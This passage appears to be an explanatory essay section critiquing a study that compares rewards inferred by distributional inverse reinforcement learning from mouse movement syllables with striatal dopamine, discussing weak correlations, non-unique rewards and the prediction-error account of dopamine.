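If a reward is something in an animal's brain, a neuroscientist might be able to measure it. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) tried to compare inferred rewards with dopamine, a chemical that helps animals learn which actions to repeat. They used recordings by Markowitz and colleagues (2023) of mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards. The recordings divide the mice's movements into short units called syllables, such as grooming and sniffing, and include dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Wu and colleagues treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action, with ten syllables and 159 sequences in total.

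Dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same move, so the method infers a distribution of rewards for each move instead of a single number. It looks for rewards under which, for any given threshold, the animal's total return is at least as likely to exceed it as the return from other policies. By default, it also assumes that the agent judges its prospects by the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and separate evidence would be needed to show that a mouse is that cautious.

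The average inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at around 0.3, so each accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. The best match came from a version that allowed lopsided distributions. Wu and colleagues had chosen this family of distributions because neuroscientists already knew that dopamine signals are lopsided, so a match in shape is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the family for another reason.

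The correlation between the averages is also hard to interpret because rewards that fit behaviour equally well needn't correlate equally well with dopamine. In the two-place world, the reward for attraction to B is 0 for staying, 0 for going and 3.15 for returning, while the reward for aversion to A is −1.49, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two is only 0.5. If dopamine matched the first perfectly and an analyst inferred the second, she would find a correlation of 0.5 and might attribute the weak match to her recording equipment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't recover a unique reward and that the result depends on the prior and the family of distributions.

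Even a perfect correlation would confirm the inferred reward only if dopamine represents reward, which is an auxiliary assumption. Markowitz and colleagues provided some support for it by showing that a simulated agent with the recorded dopamine as its reward reproduced the mice's transitions between syllables. But according to a well-known theory that Schultz, Dayan and Montague set out in 1997, dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

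r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error is the reward after potential shaping, with the animal's own value function as the potential, so the simulation could have succeeded under either theory. For a softmax chooser, the average prediction error for an action is ln π(a | s), which is also the trivial solution. Dopamine could then correlate with an inferred reward simply because both reflect how often the mouse makes each move.

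Experimenters can separate reward from prediction error by using a reward they control. In the monkey experiments behind the 1997 theory, dopamine neurons responded to unexpected juice, but stopped responding to it once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted it. A neuroscientist could give mice food with and without a warning and record from the same part of the striatum. If the response to the food is much smaller after a warning, she shouldn't treat dopamine there as a direct measure of reward.
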